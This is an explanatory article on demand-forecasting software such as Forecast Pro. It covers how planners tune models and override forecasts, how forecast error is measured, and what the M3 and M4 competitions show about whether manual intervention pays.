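# Commercial forecasting software and manual intervention: accuracy, cost and reproducibility

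## How companies forecast with software, and where people step in

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of each product customers will buy in the coming weeks or months. Manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers need these estimates because they must buy materials, schedule production and position stock before orders arrive. A large company may need thousands of new forecasts every week or month, so most companies leave the first calculation to software, such as the commercial package Forecast Pro. "Production forecasting" here means this routine forecasting for operations, not predicting a factory's output.

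Companies often change the software's forecast before using it. The number the program calculates is the system forecast. A planner, the employee who reviews that number, may replace it with another. This change is an override, which research papers usually call a judgemental adjustment. The number the company then acts on is the final forecast, whether or not anyone has changed it. People also intervene before the calculation, when they choose a model, its settings or the events it should allow for. This is model tuning. Manual intervention includes both tuning and overrides. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), an overview of the field, describes making a formal forecast and then adjusting it by judgement as common practice.

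### One product through one monthly cycle

Most forecasters produce forecasts monthly. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) surveyed 120 forecasters in *Against your better judgment?* and found that 70% forecast monthly and 35% weekly, with some doing both.

At the start of the month the program reads in the latest sales and updates its model. Many companies use exponential smoothing, a family of methods that gives the most weight to recent sales and steadily less to older ones. Its simplest form is

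new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest sales − old forecast)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the forecast responds to new data. Suppose that the old forecast for last month was 590 units, that the SKU sold 640, and that α is 0.2. The forecast was 50 units too low, a fifth of 50 is 10, and the system forecast for the coming month is 600. To fit the model, the program tries different values of α on past sales and keeps the one that would have produced the smallest errors. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. None of this arithmetic contains any information about next month's price cut, which will affect the forecast only once it has affected sales.

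Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, observed the forecasting process at three manufacturers with a monthly cycle and one retailer with a weekly cycle. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales generally met to review the system forecasts and agree the final ones, with promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock figures and news of customers to hand. The software could also highlight products with large recent errors for the meeting's attention. Fildes and Petropoulos, in *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice*, report that 89% of the practitioners they surveyed relied on email to share information inside the company and 79% on meetings, while fewer than two in five used dedicated software.

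Suppose the meeting raises the forecast for this SKU from 600 to 650 units. The final forecast then goes to the people or programs that place orders. A simple ordering rule adds safety stock to the forecast and subtracts the stock on hand. With 60 units of safety stock and 150 on hand, the company orders 560 units instead of the 510 it would have ordered using the system forecast. If customers then buy 580, the month ends with 130 units in the warehouse instead of 80. If they want 690, the override prevents a shortage of 30.

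Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, studied the weekly forecasting cycle of a large UK retailer with around 50,000 SKUs. The retailer's SAP software used 120 weeks of sales, the promotional plan and the calendar to forecast demand for every SKU in every store. The forecast horizon ranged from 6 to 34 weeks, depending on whether the product was imported and whether it was on promotion. After planners adjusted the forecasts, the system split the weekly figures into days, and the retailer used the daily forecasts to order from suppliers, control stock and schedule staff.

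A forecast is also different from the plan that a company builds on it. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a firm that expects to sell 106 units but decides to stock 116, because running out would cost more than holding a surplus. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, place such allowances in the planning stage, where managers combine the forecast with a target service level (roughly, how reliably the company wants to have the product in stock). But in the 2007 survey, 62.7% of respondents said they adjusted forecasts to reflect the relative benefits of forecasting too high and too low. If an override already contains a safety margin and the ordering rule adds another, the company pays for extra stock to cover the same risk twice.

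### Where people intervene

People can change the outcome at three points in this cycle, two of them before the system forecast exists.

**Choosing the model and its settings.** Most packages can select a model automatically, a procedure Forecast Pro calls expert selection. An analyst can instead impose a model or alter its settings. In the example above, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 would lift the system forecast from 600 to 615, because the program would treat more of last month's strong sales as lasting. An analyst can also choose how much sales history the program uses. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe a company whose forecasters never fitted their methods to data more than three years old, on the grounds that "back then the trends were different". The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had tested this belief.

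**Coding known events.** An analyst can mark the periods in which a promotion, holiday or strike took place, and those in which the next one is due. The program turns these marks into an indicator variable, equal to 1 in the marked periods and 0 in the others, and estimates the size of the effect from past sales. If earlier promotions raised this SKU's sales by 30 units on average, the system forecast for a promotional month becomes 630. Sroginis points out that this requires less from the analyst than an override does, since the analyst supplies only the timing and the program supplies the amount. The method works for events with a sales record, such as recurring holidays, but not for a novel sporting event or a first-time product launch. Analysts can also easily code too many events, and a model with many spurious events in its history will fit random movements in past sales.

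**Overriding the output.** Here the planner supplies both the timing and the amount. The retailer's software let planners enter a new value, add or subtract units, or change the forecast by a percentage, and they mostly used percentages. An override can draw on anything the planner has heard, including news that no model could use, but it can also repeat information already in the model. If an analyst has coded the promotion and planners then add 50 units for it at the meeting, the final forecast becomes 680 and counts the promotion twice.

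Any later evaluation depends on which of these routes a change took. Comparing the system forecast with the final forecast shows only the effects of overrides. The system forecast already includes the effects of model tuning, and the only way to see them is to rerun the software on its automatic settings.

### How to express the error

When the month is over, the company can compare forecasts with sales. Write A for actual sales, F for the forecast, |A − F| for the size of the miss regardless of its direction, and n for the number of forecasts under evaluation. Four measures recur in the research on forecasting:

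- **MAPE**, the mean absolute percentage error: (100 / n) × Σ ( |A − F| / A )
- **MdAPE**, the median absolute percentage error: the median of the n values of 100 × |A − F| / A
- **sMAPE**, the symmetric version: (100 / n) × Σ ( |A − F| / ((A + F) / 2) )
- **MASE**, the mean absolute scaled error: the mean of |A − F| over the n forecasts, divided by the mean of |Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁| over the past sales Y to which the company fitted the model

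MASE divides the forecasts' average error by the average error that a naive forecast, which repeats the last value, would have made in the past. A MASE below 1 therefore means that the forecasts missed by less, on average, than the naive method did in the past.

The figures of 600 and 650 come from a worked example in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, in which actual sales were 580. The table adds the naive forecast of 640, which is last month's sales, and an assumed average error of 40 units for past naive forecasts of this SKU.

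| Forecast | Miss in units | Percentage error | Symmetric percentage error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System forecast, 600 | 20 | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0.50 |
| Final forecast, 650 | 70 | 12.1% | 11.4% | 1.75 |
| Naive forecast, 640 | 60 | 10.3% | 9.8% | 1.50 |

The override raised the error from 3.4% to 12.1%, making the forecast less accurate than if the company had copied last month's sales. The planners raised the forecast when they should have lowered it. This is called a wrong-sided override, and it always makes a forecast less accurate. One month for one SKU is not evidence about planners in general, and the accuracy measures start to give conflicting results only when a company averages over many products.

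If five SKUs have percentage errors of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 165, their mean error (MAPE) is 40% and their median error (MdAPE) is 10%. One bad miss causes most of that gap, so a report that gives only one of the two measures can make the forecasts look worse or better than they were. Extreme percentages are common among slow sellers, because a forecast of 12 against sales of 2 is an error of 500%, and the MAPE is undefined when sales are zero. The sMAPE cannot exceed 200%, but when sales are zero it is 200% for every positive forecast, whatever the size of the miss. MASE can be used with months of zero sales as long as past sales varied. Organisers of forecasting competitions, in which researchers test methods on large collections of data, have used both sMAPE and MASE.

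Companies mostly use simpler measures. In the 2007 survey, 44.2% of respondents used the MAPE, and a quarter named no error measure. At two of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied directly, the software calculated percentage error by dividing the miss by the forecast rather than by actual sales. With that formula, the override to 650 has an error of 10.8% instead of 12.1%, and a planner can improve the score by inflating the forecast.

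### How common intervention is

The same survey is the usual source for how widely companies rely on judgement. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, its published version, covers 149 forecasters, most of them in the United States. They estimated that on average about 25% of their forecasts came from statistical methods alone, 25% from judgement alone and 50% from a mixture. Within the mixture, overriding the system forecast was about twice as common as averaging a statistical forecast with a separate human one.

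Sroginis compared these answers with those from three other surveys, by Sanders and Manrodt in 2003, Weller and Crone in 2012, and Fildes and Petropoulos in 2015.

| Survey | Respondents | Judgement alone | Statistics alone | Average of the two | System forecast with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Manrodt, 2003 | 240 | 30% | 29% | 41% with overrides | included at left |
| Fildes and Goodwin, 2007 | 149 | 25% | 25% | 17% | 33% |
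| Weller and Crone, 2012 | 59 | 24% | 32% | no figure | 44% |
| Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015 | 42 | 14% | 30% | 19% | 37% |

Purely statistical forecasts never made up more than about a third of the total. The share based on judgement alone seems to have fallen, but the later samples are small and the surveys questioned different kinds of company, so the decline may partly reflect who answered. All the figures are respondents' own estimates. Fildes and Goodwin recruited most of their respondents at conferences for forecasting practitioners, and they suspected that such people follow better practice than their colleagues elsewhere. In the working-paper version, 57% of respondents said that senior managers changed their forecasts, in 29% of cases without consulting them.

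The share of forecasts that planners change varies widely between companies. In the firms that Fildes and Goodwin observed directly, planners changed about 8% of the forecasts at a retailer and 91% at a food manufacturer. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, which is probably the main reason they changed so few.

These surveys are old, and recent ones ask different questions. For *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, the consultants Garro, Caffrey and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in late 2025. Over 70% of the companies had invested in advanced planning systems, yet many planners went back to spreadsheets or older tools, and fully autonomous planning "remains an aspiration". RELEX, which sells planning software, surveyed 514 retail, manufacturing and supply chain leaders about AI in January 2026. Of these, 54% wanted AI to make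 recommendations and people to make the final decision, and 10% would trust it to make fully independent decisions (The Shelby Report, 2026). These results cover investment and attitudes but not the share of forecasts that people change, so the 50% from 2007 should not be quoted as a current figure.

Better software has not removed the review step. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Managers kept correcting the forecasts. They made smaller changes as the system improved, but reacted more strongly to its errors than to those of a traditional model. The research firm Gartner (2025) predicts that 70% of large organisations will use AI-based forecasting by 2030, and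 promotes "touchless" forecasting, which runs without regular human intervention. For planning as a whole, Gartner expects only 5% of the organisations that automate some of their planning to make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously by 2030, according to Gibson (2026) in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes automating the review itself by having an AI agent revise the system forecast, within set limits and with evidence for each change.

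Manual review takes time and can make a good forecast worse, whoever does it. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), an analysis of about 147,000 forecasts, found that overrides improved the forecasts for only slightly more than half of SKUs. A company therefore has to ask when the review is worth the time, and whether anyone can tell before the sales figures come in.

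## What Forecast Pro decides automatically and what it leaves to the analyst

What a planner can usefully add to a forecast depends on what the software has already taken into account. Robert Goodrich and Eric Stellwagen developed Forecast Pro, a product of the Massachusetts company Business Forecast Systems. The copyright notice in Stellwagen and Darin's *Forecast Pro TRAC Reference* (2020) starts in 1990. An early article in Quirk's, a market research magazine, described a PC package with three methods (exponential smoothing, Box-Jenkins models and regression) and programmed rules to guide the user to one of them. Business Forecast Systems' *What's New in Forecast Pro 100 Version 12* (2021) announced the addition of machine learning.

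### How expert selection chooses a model

Unless an analyst intervenes, Forecast Pro's expert selection chooses a model separately for each item, using only that item's past sales. *Forecast Pro Statistical Reference Manual* (Stellwagen and Goodrich, 2017) describes the selection sequence before machine learning was added.

The program first checks the length of the history. If there are fewer than five data points, too few to fit a model, it uses a simple average of recent sales.

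The program then checks for histories with many zeros or very small numbers, which are common among spare parts. For items that sell only occasionally, it can use Croston's model, which multiplies the estimated probability of a sale in any period by the estimated size of a typical sale. An item that sells in one month out of four, usually 20 units at a time, gets a forecast of 5 units a month. For items with small whole-number sales, the program fits one of two probability distributions, the Poisson or the negative binomial. Both kinds of model give the same forecast for every future month, so a flat forecast is not necessarily an error.

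For most other items, the program chooses between exponential smoothing and the Box-Jenkins or ARIMA family of models, which predict each value from the item's own earlier values and from earlier forecast errors. It first runs a series of tests on the data and applies rules that may decide between the two families. Stellwagen and Goodrich do not list these rules, although they recommend exponential smoothing for histories shorter than about 40 points. If the rules give no clear answer, the program holds back the latest data, forecasts them with a model from each family, and chooses between the two based on the results.

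Forecast Pro also has to pick a model within each family. The exponential smoothing family has twelve models, which combine four kinds of trend with three kinds of seasonal pattern. The trend can be absent, steady, fading or exponential. The seasonal pattern can be absent, add a fixed number of units or multiply sales by a percentage. Expert selection leaves out the three models with exponential growth because their forecasts can grow unrealistically fast. It also drops the seasonal models if there is less than two years of data, and the multiplicative ones if the history contains zeros or negative values. A Christmas product with 18 months of sales therefore gets a forecast with no Christmas peak unless an analyst intervenes.

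The program fits the remaining candidates and takes the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that combines a model's past errors with a penalty for complexity. Forecast Pro's version is

BIC = s × T^(n / 2T)

where s is the root mean square error on past sales (the square root of the average squared error), T is the number of data points and n is the number of parameters that the program had to estimate. Simple exponential smoothing has one parameter, α. The Winters model, which adds a trend and a seasonal pattern, has three. With 48 months of sales, the penalty multiplies the error by 1.04 for the simple model and by 1.13 for Winters. If the simple model has a past error of 40 units, its BIC is 41.6. A Winters model with an error of 38 units scores 42.9 and loses, while one with an error of 36 scores 40.6 and wins. The two extra parameters have to reduce the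 past error by about 8% to justify themselves, or by about 12% if there are only 24 months of data.

The BIC penalizes complexity because a complicated model can fit random movements in past sales and then forecast badly. The penalty does not remove this problem entirely. Stellwagen and Goodrich describe the relationship between past fit and forecasting performance as "much looser than one would expect". The BIC can also compare only models of the same family, so choosing between exponential smoothing and Box-Jenkins may need a test on withheld data.

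The program uses a similar test to decide whether to replace the model selected by BIC with a more specialised seasonal one. By default, it considers one for goods such as snow shovels, which sell mainly at one time of year and whose average sales level is constant. An analyst can also let it consider models that group neighbouring weeks and estimate 26 or 13 seasonal effects instead of 52.

For Box-Jenkins models, the program first decides whether to convert sales to logarithms or square roots, and whether to model the changes in sales instead of sales. It then compares candidate models by BIC. It uses approximations to save time, and sometimes chooses a model whose BIC is slightly above the lowest.

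The *Overview* of Forecast Pro's machine learning feature describes an implementation of XGBoost, an open-source method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting weaknesses in the earlier ones. A decision tree is a set of branching rules. In the vendor's example, the rules use only the month and give a forecast of 200 units for June. In the automatic version, the program constructs inputs such as season and trend from the sales history, and uses rules and tests on withheld data to set the size and number of the trees.

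A machine learning model is harder for a planner to check than an exponential smoothing model. In exponential smoothing, a seasonal index of 1.2 for December means that December sales are 20% above the underlying level. For machine learning, the program shows how much each input contributed to the model's accuracy, but not whether it raised or lowered the forecast, or by how much. A planner may therefore be unable to tell whether the forecast already includes the effect of a price cut.

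Research published before this addition gave little reason to expect it to improve forecasts. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared popular machine learning methods with eight traditional ones on 1,045 monthly series and found the traditional methods more accurate at every forecast horizon. That study is now old, and it did not test Forecast Pro's implementation, which is one of several candidates alongside the statistical models.

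Like simple exponential smoothing, all these automatic models use only an item's own history. Duke University's *Automatic Forecasting Software*, an independent review of an early version of Forecast Pro, found that the program's advice on models was usually sound. It also warned that the built-in expert "does not understand your data" and that the user remains responsible for the result.

### Tests on withheld data

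Analysts can run their own tests by choosing how many recent periods to withhold, and the program fits its model to the rest. In a static test, it then forecasts all the withheld periods from a single starting point, so one unusual month just before or after that point can change the whole result.

Forecast Pro's current manual also describes a rolling test, using an example with six withheld points. If these are the months from July to December, the program fits the model to sales up to June and forecasts all six months. It then adds July's actual sales and forecasts August to December, adds August's sales and forecasts September to December, and continues until the data run out. This gives six one-step forecasts, five two-step forecasts and so on, down to a single six-step forecast, for a total of 21 forecasts, compared with six from the static test.

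The program does not re-estimate the model's coefficients as it moves through the withheld months. If α was 0.2 in June, it stays at 0.2 throughout. July's sales change the estimated level of demand but not α, which sets how quickly that level responds to new data. This keeps the withheld months out of the fitting, but the test may slightly understate the accuracy of a company that refits its models every month.

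The 21 errors contain less information than 21 independent errors would, since they all depend on the same six months of sales. A strike in October would affect the errors of all four forecasts of October sales and then distort the starting level for the November and December forecasts. Six months also cover only half a seasonal cycle. If an analyst tries a dozen models on the same six months, one may well forecast them best by luck.

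Forecast Pro's tutorial *Comparing an Alternative Model* shows how to replace expert selection with a three-month moving average for every item and compare the errors of the two on withheld data. Testing a whole group provides more errors to compare, since six months of withheld data give six one-step errors for a single SKU but 1,200 for 200 similar SKUs. Stellwagen and Goodrich note that business data are often too irregular for one item's history to identify the best model. They suggest that choosing one model for a group of similar items could be more accurate than expert selection, though it would take more work at the start.

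### What the analyst can change

An analyst can take over as much of the process as the company wants. The analyst can exclude machine learning, Box-Jenkins and the specialised seasonal models from expert selection, and excluding machine learning also makes the program considerably faster. The analyst can also choose a family of models and let the program select within it, or specify the exact model. Forecast Pro attaches a short code, called a modifier, to each customised item to record the change, and uses the same specification in the next run.

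Event codes bring promotions and other irregular events into the model. In exponential smoothing, each type of event has an index that works like a seasonal index, except that it applies whenever the event takes place and not in a fixed month. After each event the program updates the index:

new index = λ × (actual sales / underlying sales) + (1 − λ) × old index

Underlying sales are the program's estimate of what the SKU would have sold without the event, and λ works like α in simple exponential smoothing. Suppose the old index is 1.20, λ is 0.3, and an SKU with underlying sales of 600 units sells 780 during a promotion. This promotion raised sales by 30%, so the new index is 0.3 × 1.30 + 0.7 × 1.20 = 1.23, and the forecast for the next promotion will be 23% above the underlying level. The analyst still has to decide which promotions share a code. If a small discount and a two-for-one offer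 share one, the program will blend their effects and probably forecast both badly.

To include prices or advertising in a forecast, an analyst can build a regression or a custom machine learning model. Both need past and future values of these variables. For machine learning, Forecast Pro can fill gaps in the future values with forecasts from expert selection, but any errors in those forecasts carry over into the sales forecast.

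New products need more help from the analyst because they have no history for the program to analyse. The analyst can borrow the sales pattern of an earlier product. In an example from Stellwagen and Goodrich, a new product has sold 500 units in its first five periods. The earlier product had made 40% of its launch sales by that point, so the program estimates total launch sales of 1,250 and spreads them over the launch period in the same proportions as the earlier product's. The program does the arithmetic, but the analyst has to choose the earlier product, and the accuracy of the forecast depends on that choice.

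The analyst also decides how to reconcile forecasts for single products with forecasts for product groups. Suppose the program forecasts 100, 60 and 40 units for three products, but 220 for the group. The company could work from the bottom up and use the sum of the product forecasts, 200, or work from the top down, keeping 220 and scaling the product forecasts up to 110, 66 and 44. Stellwagen and Goodrich suggest the top-down approach for very similar products, such as different sizes of the same shoe. An analyst can also estimate seasonal patterns for the group and apply them to its members, which would add the seasonal peak to the forecast for the Christmas product with 18 months of sales.

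Forecast Pro can also flag a past month whose sales lie too far from the model's estimate and replace the figure with a more typical value. Stellwagen and Goodrich advise doing this sparingly and reviewing each case, because the correction makes past sales look smoother than they were and the forecast look more certain than it should.

The last opportunity to intervene is to override the forecast. Forecast Pro's *Capabilities* page describes a grid where users can enter overrides at any level of the product hierarchy. The program then adjusts the other levels to match. A manager who raises the forecast for a product group may therefore change the forecasts for dozens of SKUs without looking at any of them.

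Planners can add a comment to each override, and a report lists the changes. The program also archives past forecasts, both as calculated and as adjusted, and compares them with actual results. Exception reports list the items whose errors exceed a limit the user has set, and another report shows the forecast value added, which is the change in error from each step of the process. A company can use these records to check its overrides later, but they include the reason for a change only if the planner entered it.

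Stellwagen and Goodrich advise caution about overrides. They suggest reviewing high-volume products individually if there are not too many, because errors matter most there. Medium-volume products need attention only when the software flags them, and forecasts for low-volume products can run automatically. They support overriding a forecast when the planner has definite information that the program lacks, such as an order that has already arrived, but expect little from quick adjustments by eye. A company that sells automatic forecasting has a commercial reason to give this advice, so studies of real overrides are better evidence for it.

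### What other packages leave to the user

*Forecasting at Steady State?*, a 2008 INFORMS software survey, divided forecasting programs by how much the user has to specify. Automatic programs choose both the model and its parameters, semiautomatic programs estimate the parameters after the user chooses a model, and manual programs require the user to specify both. Forecast Pro starts in automatic mode but can also run semiautomatically. The survey warned that automatic programs may become black boxes for untrained users, who may accept a model without understanding its assumptions.

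Autobox also selects models automatically but specialises in the Box-Jenkins family, according to OR/MS Today's survey *Forecasting 2018* (2018). A company that relies on Autobox therefore chose the model family when it bought the software. SAS's *Model Selection Step* explains that the software narrows the list of candidate models with diagnostic tests, then selects the one that performs best on an error measure such as the MAPE. The user can set how many data points to withhold, according to SAS's *Assessing the Accuracy of the Models*. The choice of measure matters because the MAPE gives great weight to misses in months with low sales, while the root mean square error gives more weight to misses that are large in units.

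SAP belongs to a different class of software, which companies buy largely because it handles huge numbers of items and connects to their ordering and financial systems. A survey in OR/MS Today reported that SAP's basic forecasting might still rely on exponential smoothing, with automatic regression among the more advanced features in its wider range. The survey advised buyers to test such packages against well-validated software before trusting their forecasts.

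### The M3 competition

The best-known independent comparison of these programs is more than 25 years old. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reports on a contest in which academics and software companies applied 24 methods to the same 3,003 series. The entries included Forecast Pro, Autobox and ForecastX. ForecastX, made by John Galt, can also select a method automatically for each series.

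Rob Hyndman, the statistician who developed the free forecast package for the programming language R, later recalculated the scores and added results from that package. His sMAPE figures differ slightly from the published ones, for unexplained reasons. Lower scores are better in every column. For monthly and quarterly data, his MASE uses a naive forecast that repeats the value from a year earlier.

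| Method | Published sMAPE | Recalculated sMAPE | MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 | 12.76 | 1.39 | 17.42 |
| Average of two R methods | not entered | 12.77 | 1.40 | 17.68 |
| Forecast Pro | 13.19 | 13.06 | 1.47 | 18.00 |
| ForecastX | 13.49 | 13.09 | 1.42 | 17.35 |
| Forecast Pro, Box-Jenkins only | 14.01 | 13.72 | 1.54 | 19.13 |
| Autobox, entry 2 | 14.41 | 13.82 | 1.51 | 18.23 |
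| Autobox, entry 1 | 15.23 | 15.20 | 1.69 | 20.36 |
| Autobox, entry 3 | 15.33 | 15.46 | 1.57 | 19.31 |

Forecast Pro had the lowest sMAPE of the three commercial programs, but its lead over ForecastX was small, and ForecastX did better on the MAPE and MASE. Theta, a statistical method from two academic researchers, beat Forecast Pro on every measure. So did the average of the two R methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. The R methods had a slight advantage, because Hyndman ran them long after the correct answers had become public, while the original entrants had to forecast without them.

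The results are also a limited guide to the software companies use now. They predate Forecast Pro's machine learning by two decades, and few of the series resembled a company's product sales. The International Institute of Forecasters lists only 474 of the 3,003 series as monthly microeconomic data, the closest category.

If nobody adjusted Forecast Pro's main entry by hand, its scores show that it can compete without an analyst, but we can't tell from the scores whether anyone did. Hyndman's results are clearer on this point because a short script applied the two R methods to every series with no human review. Darin and Stellwagen (2020) explain in *Forecasting the M4 competition weekly data* that Forecast Pro's staff reviewed and customised the automatic forecasts for the weekly series in the later M4 competition. In *The use of an expert system in the M3 competition*, Flores and Pearce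 (2000) tested human intervention in M3 itself with a different program, originally for forecasting monthly demand for industrial products. The intervention took substantial effort and generally did not improve accuracy.

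## Does tuning the model by hand pay?

Manual work did better in the next competition of the series, M4. In 2018 Darin and Stellwagen, of the company that makes Forecast Pro, entered forecasts that they had reviewed and partly customised, and won the weekly data category. Their forecasts combined good software with expert attention, and the final score does not separate the effects of the two. The win is therefore weaker evidence for letting an analyst tune the model than it seems, though it is often the first evidence offered.

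### The winning weekly entry

According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and covered 100,000 series. Only 359 of them were weekly. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) reports that the weekly histories ranged from 80 to 2,597 weeks. The organisers held back the next 13 weeks of each weekly series for entrants to forecast, then ranked the entries on a score that combined the sMAPE and the MASE.

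Darin and Stellwagen followed the process they recommend to their customers. They chose the performance measure, produced baseline forecasts with expert selection, reviewed them, and customised the ones that needed it.

Choosing the measure first makes sense because different measures reward different forecasts. Castle and colleagues show that the sMAPE favours forecasts that are too high. If actual sales are 100 units, a forecast of 110 has a symmetric error of 9.5% and a forecast of 90 has one of 10.5%, although both miss by 10 units. A competitor who is unsure can therefore forecast slightly high. A company that sells fresh food and must throw away what it does not sell would probably want to forecast low.

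*A Strong Baseline for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2020) describes the modelling in more detail. As in expert selection, the candidates were mostly exponential smoothing and ARIMA models, but they also included regressions with seasonal terms and simple methods that repeat past values. A test on withheld data settled the unclear cases. The team treated short series that seemed seasonal individually. Finally, it modified the forecasts for series where the selected model still seemed inadequate. This step may have included overrides as well as model tuning.

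The short seasonal series are a good example of what an analyst can add. The shortest weekly histories in M4 covered about a year and a half, and expert selection tries a seasonal model only when it has at least two years of data.

Godahewa and colleagues write that the approach needs a significant amount of manual intervention. To judge whether the effort was worthwhile, a company would need to know how many series the team customised, how long this took, and how much each change reduced the error. If each review took five minutes, reviewing all 359 series once would take about 30 hours. At the same speed, the retailer with more than 26,000 forecasts a week would need over 2,000 hours every week.

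The team also lacked most of the information that planners have, because the organisers had anonymised the series. Nobody knew which product, company or country a series described, or which years it covered. Castle and colleagues conclude that this ruled out subject-matter expertise and even judgement, but Godahewa and colleagues write that the winning approach relied on "thorough domain knowledge". They can both be right if the knowledge was about forecasting, such as how to recognise a seasonal pattern in a short history or an implausible trend in a forecast. The M4 result is therefore evidence about expert model tuning, but hardly any evidence about overrides based on news from the sales department, such as a price cut planned for next month.

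### Why the win does not settle the question

Winning the category shows only that the software and the manual work together beat the other entries. The untouched forecasts from expert selection might also have won, or they might have finished well down the list. Measuring the gain from the manual work would require scoring the untouched forecasts on the same 359 series and comparing them with the customised ones.

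Forecast Pro's win may also have come from specialising in weekly data, which a fully automatic method could do too, rather than from manual work. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95% of M4, and weekly series only 0.4%, so entrants trying to win overall had almost no reason to spend time on weekly data. Forecast Pro is not among the ten best overall entries listed by Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020) in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*. Godahewa and colleagues suspect that the overall winners did poorly on the weekly series because their methods did not suit a long seasonal cycle. Forecast Pro has seasonal models designed for weekly data, and its makers looked at these series closely.

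Darin and Stellwagen argue that M4 as a whole does not represent business forecasting very well, but that "the weekly data are perhaps the most similar to business data". This would make their win more relevant to companies than a win in another category. The argument has some force, since many companies plan by the week. But the longest weekly history in M4 covers almost 50 years, and few products stay on sale that long. Castle and colleagues note that every observation in M4 is positive, whereas slow-selling SKUs have many weeks with no sales. The entrants also had no promotional calendar, prices or product hierarchy. An analyst in a company could use all three, so the competition may understate what tuning can achieve there. It may also overstate the benefit, because few companies can have the developers of their software review each forecast.

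### An automatic method for the same series

Godahewa and colleagues wanted a method for weekly data that anyone could run without manual work, and they published their code. The method combines the forecasts of four models, which they chose partly because the models differ and so tend to make different errors.

The main difficulty with weekly data is the length of the year. A year has about 52.18 weeks, so a model that assumes exactly 52 will slip by about a week every five or six years. A model with a separate seasonal index for each week also has to estimate 52 of them, often from only two or three years of sales. Two of the four models avoid both problems by building the seasonal pattern from pairs of smooth waves, called Fourier terms:

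sin(2πkt / s) and cos(2πkt / s)

Here t is the week number, s is the length of the year in weeks (not necessarily a whole number), and k is 1 for the first pair, 2 for the second and so on. The first pair rises and falls once a year and the second twice a year. Three pairs need only six coefficients and are enough for a smooth pattern with a few peaks, but a pattern with a sharp peak in a single week needs many more pairs.

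One of these two models, dynamic harmonic regression, uses Fourier terms for a seasonal pattern that stays the same from year to year, and an ARIMA model for the short-term movements around it. The other, TBATS, also uses Fourier terms, but chooses automatically whether to include features such as a trend or a transformation of the data. The third model is Theta, which did well in M3. Godahewa and colleagues used it without a seasonal pattern, as a simple model for series too short to show one. The fourth is a recurrent neural network, a machine learning model that processes a sequence step by step. Unlike the other three, which learn from one series at a time, the network learns from all 359 together, so it can pick up patterns that are hard to see in a single short history.

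The method then has to decide how much weight to give each model. It holds back the last 13 weeks of the available history, and each model forecasts them from the earlier data. With 359 series and 13 weeks, this gives 4,667 cases in which the program knows both the four forecasts and the right answer. A single regression uses these cases to find the weights that best predict the actual values from the forecasts, with everything in logarithms. It chooses the weights to minimise

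total squared error + λ × (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

where w₁ to w₄ are the weights, none of which can be negative, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This is lasso regression. The penalty makes every bit of weight cost something, so a model that adds little to the others ends up with a weight near zero or exactly zero. The program chooses λ by fitting the regression to part of the cases and testing it on the rest. Finally, the four models produce new forecasts from the full history, and the program combines them with the weights it has already found.

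Because the regression works in logarithms, the combination is a weighted geometric average. For example, two models with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and forecasts of 600 and 660 units would give a combined forecast of about 614. For the M4 weekly data, TBATS received a weight of 0.71, the neural network 0.24, and Theta and dynamic harmonic regression almost nothing. On some of the other data that Godahewa and colleagues tried, the network received nearly all the weight, so the same procedure can adapt to different collections of series without an analyst.

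### Did the automatic method beat the manual one?

The lasso combination had a mean sMAPE of 6.42 on the M4 weekly series, about 2.4% lower than the best original entry's 6.58. For an SKU that sells 600 units, the difference in error is roughly one unit.

Godahewa and colleagues attribute the 6.58 to "the original top solution" without naming it. Elsewhere they name Forecast Pro's entry as the winner of the weekly category, so the score is very probably Forecast Pro's. However, the official ranking also used the MASE, so the category winner may not have had the lowest sMAPE.

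On the MASE, the lasso combination scored 2.112 and would have come third. A score above 2 is not as bad as it sounds, because the MASE compares errors on forecasts up to 13 weeks ahead with the average change from one week to the next. Second place in the original results went to FFORMA, another automatic method, with 2.108. It calculates 42 features of each series, such as the strength of its trend, and uses decision trees to turn them into weights for a set of models. An automatic method therefore came near the top on one of the two measures before anyone had seen the actual values.

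The lasso combination did not have to meet that condition. Godahewa and colleagues published their method two years after the organisers released the held-back data on 4 July 2018. They did not use the test weeks to set the weights, but they knew which kinds of method had done well in M4 and could see how each version of their own scored.

They tried six versions of the lasso regression. Some added features of the series to the inputs, and some used separate weights for each of the 13 weeks. The table compares the best two with a plain average of the same four models and with the neural network alone. It also includes Card, the automatic method that Castle, Doornik and Hendry entered in the competition itself.

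| Automatic method | Test data public at the time | Mean sMAPE | Mean MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso combination, best version | Yes | 6.42 | 2.112 |
| Lasso combination, second-best version on sMAPE | Yes | 6.87 | 2.259 |
| Plain average of the four models | Yes | 6.84 | 2.142 |
| Neural network alone | Yes | 7.77 | 2.482 |
| Card | No | 6.73 | 2.30 |

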